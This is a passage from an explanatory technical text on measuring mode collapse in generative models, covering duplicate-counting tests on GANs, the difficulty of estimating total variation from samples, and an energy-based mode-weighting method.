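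The duplicates were not copies of training images, so the problem was a lack of variety, not memorisation. The number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, which fits the later finding by Lin and colleagues that a larger discriminator preserves more modes. These results describe the GANs of 2017, but the test works on any model whose duplicates people can recognise. It failed on variational autoencoders, another type of image generator, because their faces were too blurry to compare.

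The test needs a sample of roughly √K outputs to find its first repeats, and about 14 times as many to estimate K to within 10%. It is poor at detecting a single lost mode. If a model with a million equally likely outputs drops a tenth of them, the expected number of matches among 10,000 samples rises from 50 to 56, which is less than the random variation of about 7. The test can also understate a model's variety. A model that produces one image 10% of the time will probably repeat it within 20 samples, however varied the rest of its output is.

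### Why total variation is hard to estimate

Computing TV directly between a finite sample and a continuous model can't reveal dropped modes, because the result is always 1. The sample puts all its probability on its 10,000 photographs, while the model gives them a total probability of 0, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to individual points. The TV would still be 1 even if the model equalled p and the sample contained a million photographs.

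Sorting outcomes into bins avoids the problem but introduces noise. With K equally likely bins and n samples from each distribution, the estimated TV between two identical distributions is about √(K/(πn)). For 100 bins and 10,000 samples, that is 0.056. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals gives 10 billion bins, and reducing the noise to 0.1 would then take about 300 billion samples. Wider bins need fewer samples, but they can put a lost mode in the same bin as a surviving one.

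The number of dimensions matters much less if we can calculate both p and q for each outcome, as we can for a large language model and its draft model. TV is then the average of max(0, 1 − q/p) over outcomes drawn from p. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 samples give a standard error of at most 0.005.

When a known energy function defines the target, one can instead compare the weights of whole modes. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, searches for low-energy points from many random starts and estimates each mode's weight from the depth and curvature of its well. Each weight is then compared with the fraction of the model's samples that fall nearest to that mode. Adding up the shortfalls, over the modes where the fraction is below the weight, gives the TV between the two sets of mode weights. On artificial targets, the estimate was within 0.001 of the true value and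 took 2.7% as much compute as training the model.

The search can also miss modes. In one run it found only four of eight, and the estimate was off by 0.29 even though the method's warning signs indicated no problem. Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can rule out another mode, because a mode could always lie far from every point the search has tried.
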